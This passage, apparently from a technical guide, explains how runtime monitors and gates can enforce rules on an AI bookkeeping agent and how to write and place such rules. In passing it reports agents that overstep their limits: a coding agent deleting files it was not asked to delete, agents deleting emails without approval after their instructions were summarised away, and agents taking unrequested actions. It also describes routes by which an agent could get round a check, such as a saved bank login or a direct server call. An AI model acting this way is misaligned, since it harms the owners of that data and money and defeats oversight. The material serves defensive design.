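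### Leaks that show only when runs are compared

The ban on letting the confidential ledger influence outgoing messages fails Schneider's first condition. Two runs could have the same supplier, order and invoice but different ledgers. In one, the ledger shows plenty of cash and the agent emails an offer to pay early for a discount. In the other, cash is short and the agent's email makes no offer. Each email is harmless alone, but the difference between them reveals information about the ledger. To decide whether the first email leaked anything, a monitor would need to know what the agent would have written if the ledger had been different.

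Ruling out more traces never breaks a safety property, but Schneider points out that it can break an information-flow policy. Suppose the agent offers early payment at random, so its offers reveal nothing. The company then installs a gate that blocks offers whenever the ledger shows little cash. Every remaining trace was possible before, but the supplier can now infer from an offer that the company has money.

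Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, turned this old result into one about agents. Their constraint is that an agent's disclosures may depend only on information that its purpose authorises. For any two traces *t* and *t′*,

low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t′*)) ⇒ α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t′*))

"Low" stands for ordinary inputs such as the task, and "hi" for the sensitive information the agent may read. *D* selects the part of that information authorised for the purpose. "Obs" is what the agent discloses, and α keeps the aspects of it that the policy covers. If two runs have the same ordinary inputs and the same authorised information, their disclosures must match in the aspects the policy covers.

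Any trace matches itself, so a single trace always satisfies this condition. Any alarm about a single trace is therefore false, and a monitor that raises no false alarms can't catch a leak. The proof holds however the monitor decides, so using a more capable model as the monitor wouldn't help. Pandey and colleagues also tested nine language models as monitors. When the models screened the actions of a leaking pair of runs one at a time, they approved nearly all of them, but they flagged the leak when they saw both runs together.

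The company could compare runs itself by replaying an old invoice with a different ledger. But a language model may answer differently even when nothing has changed, so one difference between two replays proves little. With many replays, the company could estimate whether the ledger affects the agent's emails in general. It still couldn't tell whether the ledger affected a particular email before that email goes out.

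### Several monitors at once

When two monitors check every action and either can stop it, only traces that both accept get through, so together they enforce the conjunction of their policies. The company can therefore write the supplier check, the daily limit and the ban on sending after withdrawal as separate small programs, run them in different parts of its systems, and test each one alone.

A conjunction of policies contains only the rules somebody put into the individual policies, so it can't forbid a combination of actions that nobody wrote a rule against. This is consistent with Pandey and colleagues' argument that permissions for single actions don't add up to permission for the whole sequence.

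### Monitors that hold actions back

*More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) proposed monitors that can rewrite a program's actions as well as stop them. The paper's edit automaton can suppress an action, so that it has no outside effect, and can insert actions of its own. It can therefore hold an action back and release it later. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the theory to programs that may run forever.

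Researchers judge a monitor by two requirements. It is sound if everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it does not disturb a program that already obeys the policy. A monitor can meet the first requirement alone by blocking everything, or the second alone by allowing everything. If transparency means passing on compliant actions unchanged, monitors that can only stop a program can meet both requirements for safety properties, but not for any others. The property must also be one that a computer can check, and doing nothing must count as compliance.

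Edit automata can go further and enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. For an infinite trace σ, these satisfy

σ is valid ⇔ infinitely many finite beginnings of σ are valid

Suppose the bookkeeping agent handles one payment at a time. Its trace is invalid after each payment and becomes valid again when the agent confirms it. These valid points keep recurring as long as the agent confirms every payment. An edit automaton can exploit this by holding each payment until the agent proposes the confirmation, then releasing both, so an unconfirmed payment is never sent. Databases do the same when they apply a group of changes only once the whole group is complete.

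Payments can overlap so that one is always unconfirmed. For example, an agent might pay A, pay B, confirm A, pay C, confirm B, pay D, confirm C, and so on forever. It confirms every payment, but there is always another outstanding, so no point in the trace after the first payment is valid. Ligatti and colleagues use a similar example, a program that opens and closes resources, to show that a duty like confirming every payment isn't a renewal property. An edit automaton that had to preserve the exact order of actions would hold all the payments indefinitely. The company probably doesn't care about the order in which it pays different suppliers, so it could hold each payment separately and release it with its own confirmation.

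Holding also fails when the agent needs a response from outside. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a monitor that pretends to send an email, waits for the reply, and then decides whether to really send the email. No reply can arrive because nobody received the email. The same problem arises in the invoice case if the confirmation must quote a reference number that the bank issues after payment. The agent waits for the number while the monitor waits for the confirmation.

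*Kairos* (2026) applies this technique to language-model agents. It stages an agent's outside effects and validates them when the agent is ready to commit, while the agent continues working on provisional results. The monitor has to tell the agent about any effect it refuses. Otherwise the agent might, for example, plan its next steps as though a refused payment had gone through. A company can limit such complications by holding only the actions that it couldn't reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by whether they change nothing, have an exact inverse, allow only some form of compensation, or allow none. A lookup doesn't need to be held, and the agent can delete a draft it has created. Correcting a payment may require a refund, and the company can't take back an email that a supplier has already read.

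### Events that a monitor can only observe

Schneider had already noticed that a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties because it does not control the event that breaks them. His example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. The monitor cannot enforce this rule because time keeps passing even if it stops the program. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit.

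*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built this distinction into the theory. It divides actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and those the monitor can only observe, such as clock ticks. Two of the paper's examples look alike but differ in whether the monitor can prevent the violation.

One policy forbids logging in for three time units, or ticks, after a failure. The monitor can enforce it by blocking the login, even though it can't prevent the failure or stop time from passing. The other policy requires a delivery within three ticks of a request. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the trace is still compliant, but a fourth tick breaks the policy. The monitor can't enforce this policy because it can't block a tick.

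In general, for a monitor to enforce a policy exactly, the action that makes a violation irreparable must always be one the monitor can prevent. A computer must also be able to decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one, and the empty trace must comply.

Basin and colleagues note that most enforcement mechanisms can observe changes to users' permissions but not control them. The company's gate can still enforce the constraint on withdrawn permissions, because withdrawing access doesn't itself violate that constraint. Only a later email or payment does, and the gate can refuse both. The gate can also enforce the daily limit without controlling time, because midnight only resets the total, which can't violate the limit.

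### Gates before irreversible actions

Many agent tools can't hold an action and release it later. Once the gate allows a tool call, the email is sent or the money is transferred immediately. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses this arrangement. Before each action, the gate checks the actions that have already taken effect and the one the agent proposes. It then allows the proposed action, blocks it, or substitutes another.

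Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise which finite traces are still acceptable. The theorem assumes that the policy permits at least one trace and that the gate gets correct answers to any yes-or-no questions it relies on, such as whether a supplier is on the approved list.

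One direction of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the state of an automaton recognising acceptable traces and blocks exactly the actions that would lead to a bad state. A compliant agent never proposes such an action, so the gate never interferes with it.

The other direction starts from a policy that isn't a safety property. There must then be a forbidden endless trace with no definite point of violation, so each of its finite beginnings is also the beginning of some permitted trace. If the gate receives the forbidden trace one action at a time, its input up to each step is the same as it would be in some permitted trace, so transparency requires it to allow the action. It therefore allows the entire forbidden trace, which contradicts soundness.

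Ray's counterexample is the duty to confirm payments. Suppose the agent's first proposed action is a payment, which it will either confirm next or never confirm. The gate must decide whether to allow the payment before then, with the same information in both cases. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the money has gone and the agent has broken the constraint. If it blocks the payment when the agent would have confirmed it, it has interfered with a compliant agent. Substituting a different action also interferes, and substituting an equivalent payment leaves the original problem. Deciding at random doesn't help, because transparency requires the gate to allow the payment with probability one.

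An edit automaton avoids the dilemma by holding the payment, so Ray's gates can enforce strictly fewer policies than it can. How much the company can enforce therefore depends partly on where in the payment process it places the gate. Under the earlier grant, the agent only prepares payments and a clerk releases them, so every payment is already on hold. The company could set its payment system to withhold each draft from the clerk until the agent has lodged a confirmation to go with it. It could not do this if it had given the agent direct access to an instant payment service.

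The memory condition is easy to meet for the daily limit. If *s* is the amount already paid to a supplier that day, *v* the proposed payment and *c* the cap, the gate allows the payment when

*s* + *v* ≤ *c*

and then adds *v* to *s*. It needs one such counter for each supplier and day, and a trusted clock to determine the day. More memory lets a gate enforce more policies, but Ray shows that for sufficiently powerful counters no program can always tell whether a set of rules forbids anything at all.

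### Testing a deadline for confirmations

The obvious fix for "confirm every payment eventually" is to add a deadline, such as 24 hours. This turns the constraint into a safety property, because a violation occurs at a definite moment, when the deadline passes without a confirmation. However, a gate that can only allow or block the agent's actions can't send a missing confirmation itself.

If time is counted in hourly ticks and the agent makes a payment at noon and then does nothing, the trace is still compliant after 24 ticks without a confirmation. The next tick breaks the deadline, and the gate can't block it. Intervening at hour 20 wouldn't help either, because a gate that can only block has nothing to block when the agent is idle, and stopping the agent removes the only party able to send the confirmation. The gate can't enforce this deadline, which has the same form as Basin and colleagues'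 delivery policy.

The gate can enforce a stricter rule, a ban on payments. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) calls a policy enforceable if some enforcer can ensure compliance at all times, and transparently enforceable if that enforcer also intervenes only when a violation would otherwise follow. If the gate blocks every payment, it satisfies the deadline because no confirmation ever falls due. The deadline is therefore enforceable in the first, weaker sense, but a company that has to pay bills could not use such a gate.

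The constraints a monitor can enforce change if it can take actions itself. Bauer and colleagues described monitors that release a resource on a program's behalf when a limit is reached. In 2024, *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, developed the idea for policies with real deadlines and data. It distinguishes between actions that an enforcer can cause, suppress, or only observe. If a rule requires a firm to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request, the enforcer waits for the firm to comply and, if it has not, orders the deletion just before the deadline.

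This works only if the enforcer is fast enough. The interval *t* between clock ticks must satisfy

*t* > δ<sub>S</sub> + 2δ<sub>SE</sub> + δ<sub>E</sub>

where δ<sub>S</sub> is the time the system needs to report its actions and carry out commands, δ<sub>SE</sub> is the time for a message between system and enforcer, and δ<sub>E</sub> is the enforcer's own computing time, all in the worst case. With hourly ticks the company would meet this easily, and a mail server that is down at the deadline is a more realistic danger. The group later published a faster algorithm (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*).

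A small program could send payment confirmations instead of the agent, filling in the supplier, invoice number, amount and date once the bank reports that the payment succeeded. If the company can't arrange this, the gate could refuse any further payment to a supplier until the agent has confirmed the last one. The agent could still fail to confirm a payment, but each supplier would have at most one unconfirmed payment. However, one forgotten message would delay everything else the company owes that supplier. Alternatively, the gate could require the agent to announce each payment before making it, but some suppliers would then be told about payments that later fail.

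The duty to confirm can also conflict with the ban on sending anything after the company withdraws access. If the company withdraws access just after a payment, the agent must send a confirmation but is no longer allowed to. No gate can then satisfy both constraints. The company should apply the ban only to the agent and let its own software send any outstanding confirmations.

### Classifying the six constraints

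The table assumes that the gate is a reference monitor.

| Constraint | Can a gate enforce it exactly? | Nearest enforceable substitute | Cost of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only approved suppliers | Yes, with one lookup | None needed | None |
| Pay no supplier more than €10,000 a day | Yes, with a total for each supplier and day | None needed | None |
| Send no personal data to unapproved addresses | Only with an error-free test for personal data | Send nothing to unapproved addresses | A clerk handles all mail to new addresses |
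| Send nothing after the company withdraws access | Yes, from the moment the gate learns of the withdrawal | To limit the delay before that, permissions that expire unless renewed | The agent stops if renewal fails |
| Confirm every payment eventually | No, unless the gate can hold payments | The company's own software confirms by a deadline | Extra software, and standard wording only |
| Let nothing sent outside depend on the ledger | No | Keep the ledger from the agent | The agent can't use it for legitimate work |

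The ban on sending personal data has the right form for enforcement, since each offending email is a definite bad event, but the company has no reliable test for whether an email contains personal data. Ray treats "contains personal data" as a question that only a fallible judge can answer, and derives separate limits for gates that depend on such a judge. The substitute in the table needs no judge, and the agent's email token already enforces it by allowing email only to the current supplier's approved address. This rule is stricter than the company intended because it also blocks harmless messages, such as a reply to a supplier's new sales manager whose address is not yet on file.

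The remaining weakness in withdrawing access is delay. If a manager withdraws access at 10:00 and the gate receives the update at 10:02, an email the agent sends at 10:01 violates the manager's decision but not the rules the gate is enforcing. The tokens expire after 15 minutes, which caps the delay. A shorter lifetime would lower that cap but make the agent more dependent on the service that issues the tokens.

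The company has the most choice in how it enforces the ledger constraint. The simplest option is to deny the agent access to the ledger, as the earlier grant does. If the agent needs the ledger for another task, the company can use Schneider's automaton to let the agent read it and then block every message the agent tries to send. The automaton must also block payments, because a supplier learns something from being paid early. This approach blocks many emails unrelated to the ledger, and the agent can't write to anybody again until the company starts a new session with no memory of the old one.

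Labelling the ledger data and anything the agent derives from it would block fewer harmless emails. The labels can catch a copied figure, but Pandey and colleagues note that this kind of tracking misses cases where the secret affects only the agent's choice of what to say. They also cite an older method that runs the program once for each level of secrecy, which enforces the separation precisely. One copy of the agent would use the ledger for internal work, and another, which never receives the ledger, would write all the emails. The company would pay for two runs, and the copy that writes to suppliers couldn't take the company's cash into account even when a manager would want it to.

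Their proof also identifies a case without this problem. If the permitted information completely determines what goes out, the ledger cannot influence it. The company could have ordinary software choose a standard letter based on the mismatch between invoice and order, and send it at a fixed time each day. Suppliers with unusual questions would then have to wait for a clerk.

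## Turning an intended constraint into a precise rule

A gate that works perfectly can still do the wrong thing, because it enforces the rule as written, which may not be what the company meant. Suppose the cap is €10,000 a day for each supplier, but the payment tool accepts only an amount and an account number, so the rule adds up payments by account. A supplier with two accounts can then receive €20,000 a day. Two suppliers that have sold their invoices to the same finance company share an account and therefore a limit, so the gate can block money that the company owes. If the rule also ignores currency, it allows a payment of £9,500, which is worth more than €10,000, and blocks one of ¥20,000, which is worth a little over €100.

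### Why intentions are hard to write down

The mistake with accounts comes from the limited vocabulary that Schneider described. The rule can refer to accounts, but the company meant suppliers. Operating-system rules have the same problem. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can stop an agent from running Git, the usual program for recording changes to code, but concedes that an agent with its own substitute for Git would avoid the rule.

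The currency mistake has a different cause. Nobody thought of foreign invoices when writing the cap. Ravindran and Deochake caution that their fixed rules for vetting tools can give wrong decisions if an exception is missing. Exceptions are easy to miss because people record them in odd places. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a bookstore application in which publishers may view their own books, but a comment in the code lets one named publisher view a particular book that belongs to another.

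Some words have no exact test. EU law counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, so whether "the clerk who was off sick on Monday" qualifies depends on how many clerks there are and what the reader knows about them. "Clean up" is just as imprecise. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the coding agent Claude Code was casually asked to clean up a folder of five files and deleted them all. Two were rubbish, two were project documents, and one was an old settings file with the only copy of a database address and an access key.

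People who design such tests have to decide what a request covers. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a request may cover deleting generated temporary files, but not unrelated files in the same folder. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), "clean it up" covers tidying the file that the agent has already touched. A machine could check whether an agent stayed within either definition if it kept a record of which files the agent had created or changed.

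Most benchmarks for the security and safety of agents do not state precise rules. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 of them in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* and found that 61% stated no requirements at all, while another 24% stated only goals with undefined words such as "unsafe" or "private". An agent that does well on such a benchmark has not shown that it can follow a precise rule. Companies may define their requirements more carefully than the researchers who design benchmarks.

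Permission can also depend on the task. The bookkeeping agent may confirm a supplier's bank details when the supplier asks whether the company has the right account, but has no reason to include them in a query about quantities. Zheng and colleagues measured how often instructions depend on context by studying files in which software developers tell coding agents how to behave. Across 64 popular projects, they found 1,361 instructions that required or restricted something. About 17% concerned only reasoning or style, so checking the agent's actions can't determine whether it followed them. Of the other 1,127, only 26.4% contained everything needed to write a rule. Another 64.2% relied on facts about the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current request, as in "Do not update dependencies without approval." Models did most of the labelling,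 and people checked a sample of 100 statements.

Stating the scope of a task helps prevent unrequested actions even before anyone turns that scope into a rule. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which removing an explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

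### Rules that permit too much or too little

A company usually finds out quickly if a rule permits too little. The gate blocks a payment, the supplier complains, and a clerk finds the refused request in the log. If a rule permits too much, the forbidden action succeeds and looks like any other, so the company may learn of it only from an audit or a loss. Mostofa and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which Microsoft researchers exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data by sharing a dataset through a link with an overly permissive access token. Anyone who used the link only to fetch the dataset would have noticed nothing wrong. A company that changes its rules only after complaints will therefore tend to loosen them over time.

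When Zheng and colleagues had a model translate 38 written instructions into rules for their system, some prohibitions came out too narrow and others too broad. They tested the rules on 190 recorded sequences of actions, 114 of which broke an instruction. The system detected 77.2% of the violations, missing some because the prohibitions were too narrow. Overly broad prohibitions caused 17 of the 18 false blocks. The researchers then showed the model the evidence from each missed violation and let it revise the rule once, which raised detection to 94.7%. This figure comes from rerunning the same violations, so it measures how well the model repairs known gaps, whereas in ordinary use nobody has a list of the violations the system missed.

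Whoever writes the rules must also decide whether to refuse an action that no rule mentions (default-deny) or permit it (default-allow). If the bank adds a tool for setting up direct debits, an agent under default-allow can use it immediately, while an agent under default-deny must wait for a rule that permits it. Both defaults face the same unforeseen cases, but the errors under default-deny are false blocks and those under default-allow are misses. For payments, false blocks are usually preferable because the company can see and correct them. For harmless actions such as looking up postcodes, default-allow may save more trouble than it causes.

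An access rule must have an explicit default for requests it doesn't match. Rego is a language for writing access rules, which the widely used program Open Policy Agent evaluates. A Rego rule returns no result for a request it doesn't match unless its author has set a default. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, warn that some systems may treat the missing result as permission.

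Even under default-deny, a policy writer can grant far too much access and then try to cut it back. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) gives the example of a musician who wants to share songs and lyrics from two folders on Amazon's cloud. The musician's policy allows everyone to read everything, then denies access to everything outside those two folders. This works, but a reader has to work through a double negative, and deleting the second statement would make every file public. Granting access to only the two folders would avoid both problems.

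### Three drafts of the personal-data constraint

The company wants the agent to send no personal data to unapproved addresses. Let *R*(*e*) be all the recipients of an email *e*, including those in copy, and let *A* be the set of approved addresses. A first draft searches for patterns such as phone numbers, bank accounts and identity numbers:

allow *e* ⇔ *R*(*e*) ⊆ *A*, or no pattern matches *e*

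This is a default-allow rule for content. It lets the agent email "the colleague who approved this order is on sick leave until March" to an unapproved address, because the sentence matches no pattern even though it reveals health information about an identifiable person. It also blocks harmless emails that have the company's own phone number in the signature.

The second draft is the stricter substitute that the agent's email token already enforces, which ignores content:

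allow *e* ⇔ *R*(*e*) ⊆ *A*

This rule prevents any personal data from reaching an unapproved address by email. But it also stops the agent from telling some suppliers that they billed for 40 units when the company ordered 36, because their help desks create a new reply address for every query.

The third draft adds one exception, a standard form that the company's own software fills in from its records:

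allow *e* ⇔ *R*(*e*) ⊆ *A*, or *e* = form(order number, quantity ordered, quantity billed)

The agent can now send the query about the 40 units. The rule fails if the personnel department orders a special chair for an employee and numbers the order "HR-KOWALSKA-3", because the form then reveals her name. The company could allow only digits in the order number field. It would still need a clerk for anything the form can't express, such as a complaint about damaged goods.

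Hong and colleagues make a similar trade-off with an airline's instruction not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. They suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A machine can check this rule, but the rule would also block compensation for a customer who asked for it in a full sentence.

It makes sense for the company to start with the second draft. Its errors show up in the log as refused emails, and after a few weeks the company would know which standard forms are worth adding.

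### Rules from people, templates and logs

Rules written by hand are often poor. Mostofa and colleagues collected 228 public software projects that used the policy languages Rego, Cedar or OpenFGA. Between 40.6% and 55.7% of the developers' policies failed the language's official checker. Some failures were minor. For example, one project needed only to add a missing configuration file, without changing the logic of its rules.

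Rules are also hard to read. In a user study by Vatsa and colleagues, participants reviewed changes to access policies. On the hardest task, they were right 39% of the time working from the raw policy and 93% of the time with a tool that described in readable form which requests the policy allowed. The head of accounts could easily approve a rule without realising what it permits.

Templates reduce how much each company has to write. Somebody designs a check once, such as "the supplier in the payment must match the supplier on the order", and each company fills in its own tools and records. Hong and colleagues provide indirect evidence that templates could cover many requirements. They examined 126 requirements for a customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant, and judged that exact checks could enforce 93 of them (74%). Of those 93, 95% needed only simple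 mechanisms, mostly a check on the values in a tool call. The requirements that exact checks could not enforce concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. The medical policy had the lowest enforceable share and was written by models, so the figure for policies written by people might differ.

A company can also infer rules from a log of past decisions, which researchers call policy mining. Let *S*⁺ be the requests that the log shows as permitted and *S*⁻ those it shows as denied. The aim is to find a small set of rules that covers all of *S*⁺ and none of *S*⁻. A rule is a combination of attributes, such as "contractor" and "test system". Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation, Not Selection*, let a language model propose rules and keep a proposal *r* only if

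cov(*r*) ∩ *S*⁻ = ∅

where cov(*r*) is the set of requests that *r* would permit. The program then repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most remaining permitted requests. Since no surviving rule permits anything in *S*⁻, no combination of them does either. This holds even if the model's proposals are nonsense or an attacker has written them.

The certificate applies only to denials in the log. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two invented companies, each with nine true rules and a log of 2,000 permitted and 600 denied requests. They held back a fifth of each log for testing and did five runs for each company. A conventional method that looks for features shared by two or three permitted requests wrongly granted 4.8% of the held-back denials at the first company and 1.3% at the second. Adding the language model's proposals cut these rates to 1.3% and 0.2%. The model was most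 useful for rare exceptions, because it could infer plausible rules from the names of the attributes. In one run, it recovered all the true rules with the original names, but only a third of them when the names were replaced with meaningless codes.

The bookkeeping case would be harder. Clerks rarely request payments they know the company would refuse, so their records contain few denials for the filter to use. The records also include past mistakes, and mining treats every payment that went through as correct.

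### Rules that a model writes

A language model can also draft rules from a written policy. In a September 2026 study, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy gave a model 372 sentences about who may do what, and compared two ways of turning them into Rego. The direct method used a single prompt. The structured method used the same model but first split each sentence into parts, including the person, the action, the resource and any condition. It then checked the parts against a list of valid terms, generated the rule, and used error messages and automatic tests to repair it.

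The direct method produced fully correct rules for 15.3% of the sentences, and the structured method did so for 50.3%. Much of the gap arose because the direct method returned no usable rule for most sentences. On the 77 sentences where both methods produced a rule, 74.0% of the direct rules and 90.9% of the structured ones passed every check.

The direct method did worst on details that matter for security. It got five of eight denial policies wrong (62.5%) and dropped the ownership condition, such as "their own records", in three of the five policies that had one (60%). The structured method got one of the eight denial policies wrong and kept all five ownership conditions. With only five such conditions tested, the direct method's true rate of dropping them could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

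A typical faulty rule for denying an action relied on refusing everything by default and contained no explicit prohibition. Such a rule seems to work when tested alone. But if another rule lets the agent pay approved suppliers, the agent can still pay an approved supplier that is under investigation. Similarly, if the ownership condition is dropped, "Suppliers may see their own invoices" becomes a rule that lets every supplier see every invoice.

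In this study, a rule is "correct" if it compiled and passed a style check and automatic tests. The system derives its tests from the parts it extracted from the sentence, so if it misreads the sentence, it can produce both a wrong rule and a test that the rule passes. An earlier version, described in *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), had the same weakness, and both papers list separating the two steps as future work.

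Reparo, a system by Mostofa and colleagues, uses a model to generate rules from a project's code, comments and documentation, without showing it the developers' own policy. Separate models from other providers use the same evidence to write test requests with expected answers. The results show that acceptance by the language's checker is weak evidence that a rule is correct.

| Language | Developers' policies that failed the checker | Generated policies that passed after repair | Agreement with expected answers |
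|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 40.6% | 100% | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 55.7% | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 52.7% | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% |

The rules agreed with the tests less often as decisions combined more conditions. Most OpenFGA tests depended on one condition or none, while more than a third of those for Cedar and Rego depended on six or more. Some disagreements came from errors in the tests, since reviewers accepted only 91.5% to 96.9% of a sample as correct. But the rules and the tests were based on the same evidence, so some of their agreement may reflect shared misreadings.

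In a trial on 12 Cedar projects, agreement was 91.9% with all sources and 57.9% with documentation alone. A model that has only the company's six written constraints would also be working from documentation alone, without the supplier file, the payment software or the clerks' habits.

Vatsa and colleagues argue that using models to write policies is self-defeating. If the specification is complete, ordinary software can compile it, and if it is ambiguous, there is nothing to check the model's interpretation against. They had models explain 587 Amazon cloud policies and then rebuild each policy from the explanation. The reasoning models reproduced the original meaning in 36.0% to 93.7% of cases, depending on the model. The argument goes too far, because a manager who can't write a complete specification can often still say whether a particular payment should go through. But it does mean that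 someone has to review individual cases like that payment.

In some projects, a model drafts the rules and a person corrects them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves that its checker applies formal rules correctly. People corrected the model's draft of those rules by hand, but two still came out stricter than the written policy. The proofs can't reveal such errors because they start from the finished rules. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) has a model compare each rule with its original sentence to catch errors such as a rule that covers the whole "patient record" when the sentence mentions only one item in it.

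Models can also write rules for a single task. Zheng and colleagues had a model read the description of each of 361 workplace tasks and write rules for it before the agent started. Without these rules, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and the rules stopped it in 78 of them. The rules also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without them. The task descriptions in this test usually named the dangerous action. The model would not have that warning if the danger came from an instruction planted in an invoice.

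### Who writes agent policies in practice

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026) compares 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins by who writes the policy, what form it takes, and what makes the agent follow it. A product can have several policy layers, such as a plain-language instruction file and a separate list of blocked commands.

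Five of the 14 production layers counted relied on the model to follow a policy in its input, with nothing else enforcing it. None of the 13 academic proposals worked this way, and about half used a separate program that applies fixed rules without consulting a model. Ordinary users wrote the policy in four of the production layers and in none of the academic proposals. In four papers a model generated the policy and a person reviewed it, but no product did this. One reason may be the quality of the generated policies. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system whose automatically generated rules had a recall of 70.96%, meaning they missed nearly three in ten of the necessary constraints.

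The people who know what the company wants therefore tend to get the weakest enforcement, because they write in plain language. Developers and administrators can write binding rules, but they may not know why a supplier's invoices need special care. The counts are rough, since they come from public documentation and the paper names only four examples of the five layers that rely on compliance. The paper also doesn't measure how often agents broke the policies. The head of accounts should ask what happens to a sentence typed into the agent's settings page. If it only goes into the prompt, the company needs a separate binding rule for anything that matters. Systems such as *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, aim to make plain-language instructions enforceable.

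### When instructions change during the work

Suppose the head of accounts tells the agent on Monday to hold all payments to one supplier, and on Tuesday to release only the March invoice. Monday's rule would block that payment, and cancelling the rule would release every invoice. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) studied systems that read a user's request and write a policy listing the actions the agent may take. When the systems wrote a new policy for each request instead of keeping the first one, the share of later tasks the agent completed rose from 12% to 68%.

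A program that derives permissions from the user's messages must be able to identify which words the user wrote. When a conversation grows too long for a model to process, the harness has a model summarise it and continues from the summary, which is called context compaction. Some coding agents insert this summary as though the user had written it, so the program may treat the model's words as the user's instructions.

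Summaries can also state rules that nobody made. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined more than 2,000 summaries by two small models. It found restrictions that nobody had imposed in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's, and permissions that nobody had given in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher because readers checked only the summaries that an automatic filter had flagged. In an earlier batch, some of the false permissions turned approval to delete one record into approval to delete others.

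Losing a constraint seems to be more common. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent was told to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until the user approved. It obeyed in all 100 sessions until its context was compacted into a summary. It then deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found violations in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the constraints and in none when it kept them. It suggests that prohibitions get left out because summaries naturally describe progress and next steps.

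The company can avoid these failures by storing permissions outside the conversation, but it then needs a way to update them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, give each instruction and each fact a version number, and record which later decisions depend on it. If *v* is a decision derived from earlier items *u*, then

*v* is current ⇔ every *u* is available and still has the version that *v* used

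In the paper's example, a user is booking flights for two passengers and changes the date for one. The system cancels that passenger's chosen flight and leaves the other booking alone. If the new fare is $120 and the user had set a limit of $100, the system asks only whether to raise the limit for that passenger. In tests on airline and retail tasks with three models, the method made the agent's actions safer and raised its success rate.

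For the bookkeeping agent, a corrected invoice would cancel the prepared payment and the clerk's approval of it, but not the supplier's place on the approved list. Developers have to specify these dependencies in advance. If they forget to link the clerk's approval to the amount on the invoice, the approval remains valid after the correction, and the agent can use it to pay a sum the clerk never saw.

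## Where to place the check on an agent's actions

Even a well-written rule binds only the actions that reach the program enforcing it. Suppose the company checks every call to its payment tool against the €10,000 limit, but the agent's machine also holds a saved login for the bank's website. The agent could exceed the limit by paying through the website, and no log would show a refusal. Default-deny doesn't help. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) points out that if an operation never reaches an enforcement point, nobody makes a decision about it, so the default never applies.

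The same paper recommends sorting every path from the agent to an effect into those that pass a check, those that something else blocks, and the rest. If *O* is everything the agent could do, *M* the actions that pass a check and *B* the actions that are impossible for other reasons, the company is exposed to

*O* \ (*M* ∪ *B*)

A reference monitor has to check every route by which an agent can act, a requirement that Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists routes that are easy to forget, including retries, second sets of credentials, direct calls to a service, and background processes. It also warns against relying on a trial period in which the gate only records what it would have decided. Such a trial can reveal missing routes, but it doesn't block any actions.

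The company can put its check in a gateway in front of the tools, in the harness, at the boundary of an isolated machine, or in the operating system's kernel.

### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a separate program that receives the agent's tool calls and forwards those it permits. It can read the whole structured request. In *Mandato* (2026), the agent connects to the gateway as if the gateway were the tool server, and the real servers accept connections only from the gateway, which they identify cryptographically. Without that restriction, an agent that found a payment server's address could call the server directly.

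Tran and colleagues propose placing a small gateway beside each agent. The gateway can allow, redact or deny a message, or ask a user. A separate control plane, which the agents can't reach, supplies the gateway's rules. The company would run both, so the bookkeeping firm couldn't change them either. The gateway can't check anything the agent does without sending it a tool call, such as running a script on the agent's own machine.

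### Checks inside the harness

The harness has the most context. It holds the conversation, the tool's name and arguments, and the earlier steps, and it can check tools that run inside its own process and never use the network. But the bookkeeping firm can change the harness, and an agent may be able to as well if it can run code in the same process or edit the harness's settings.

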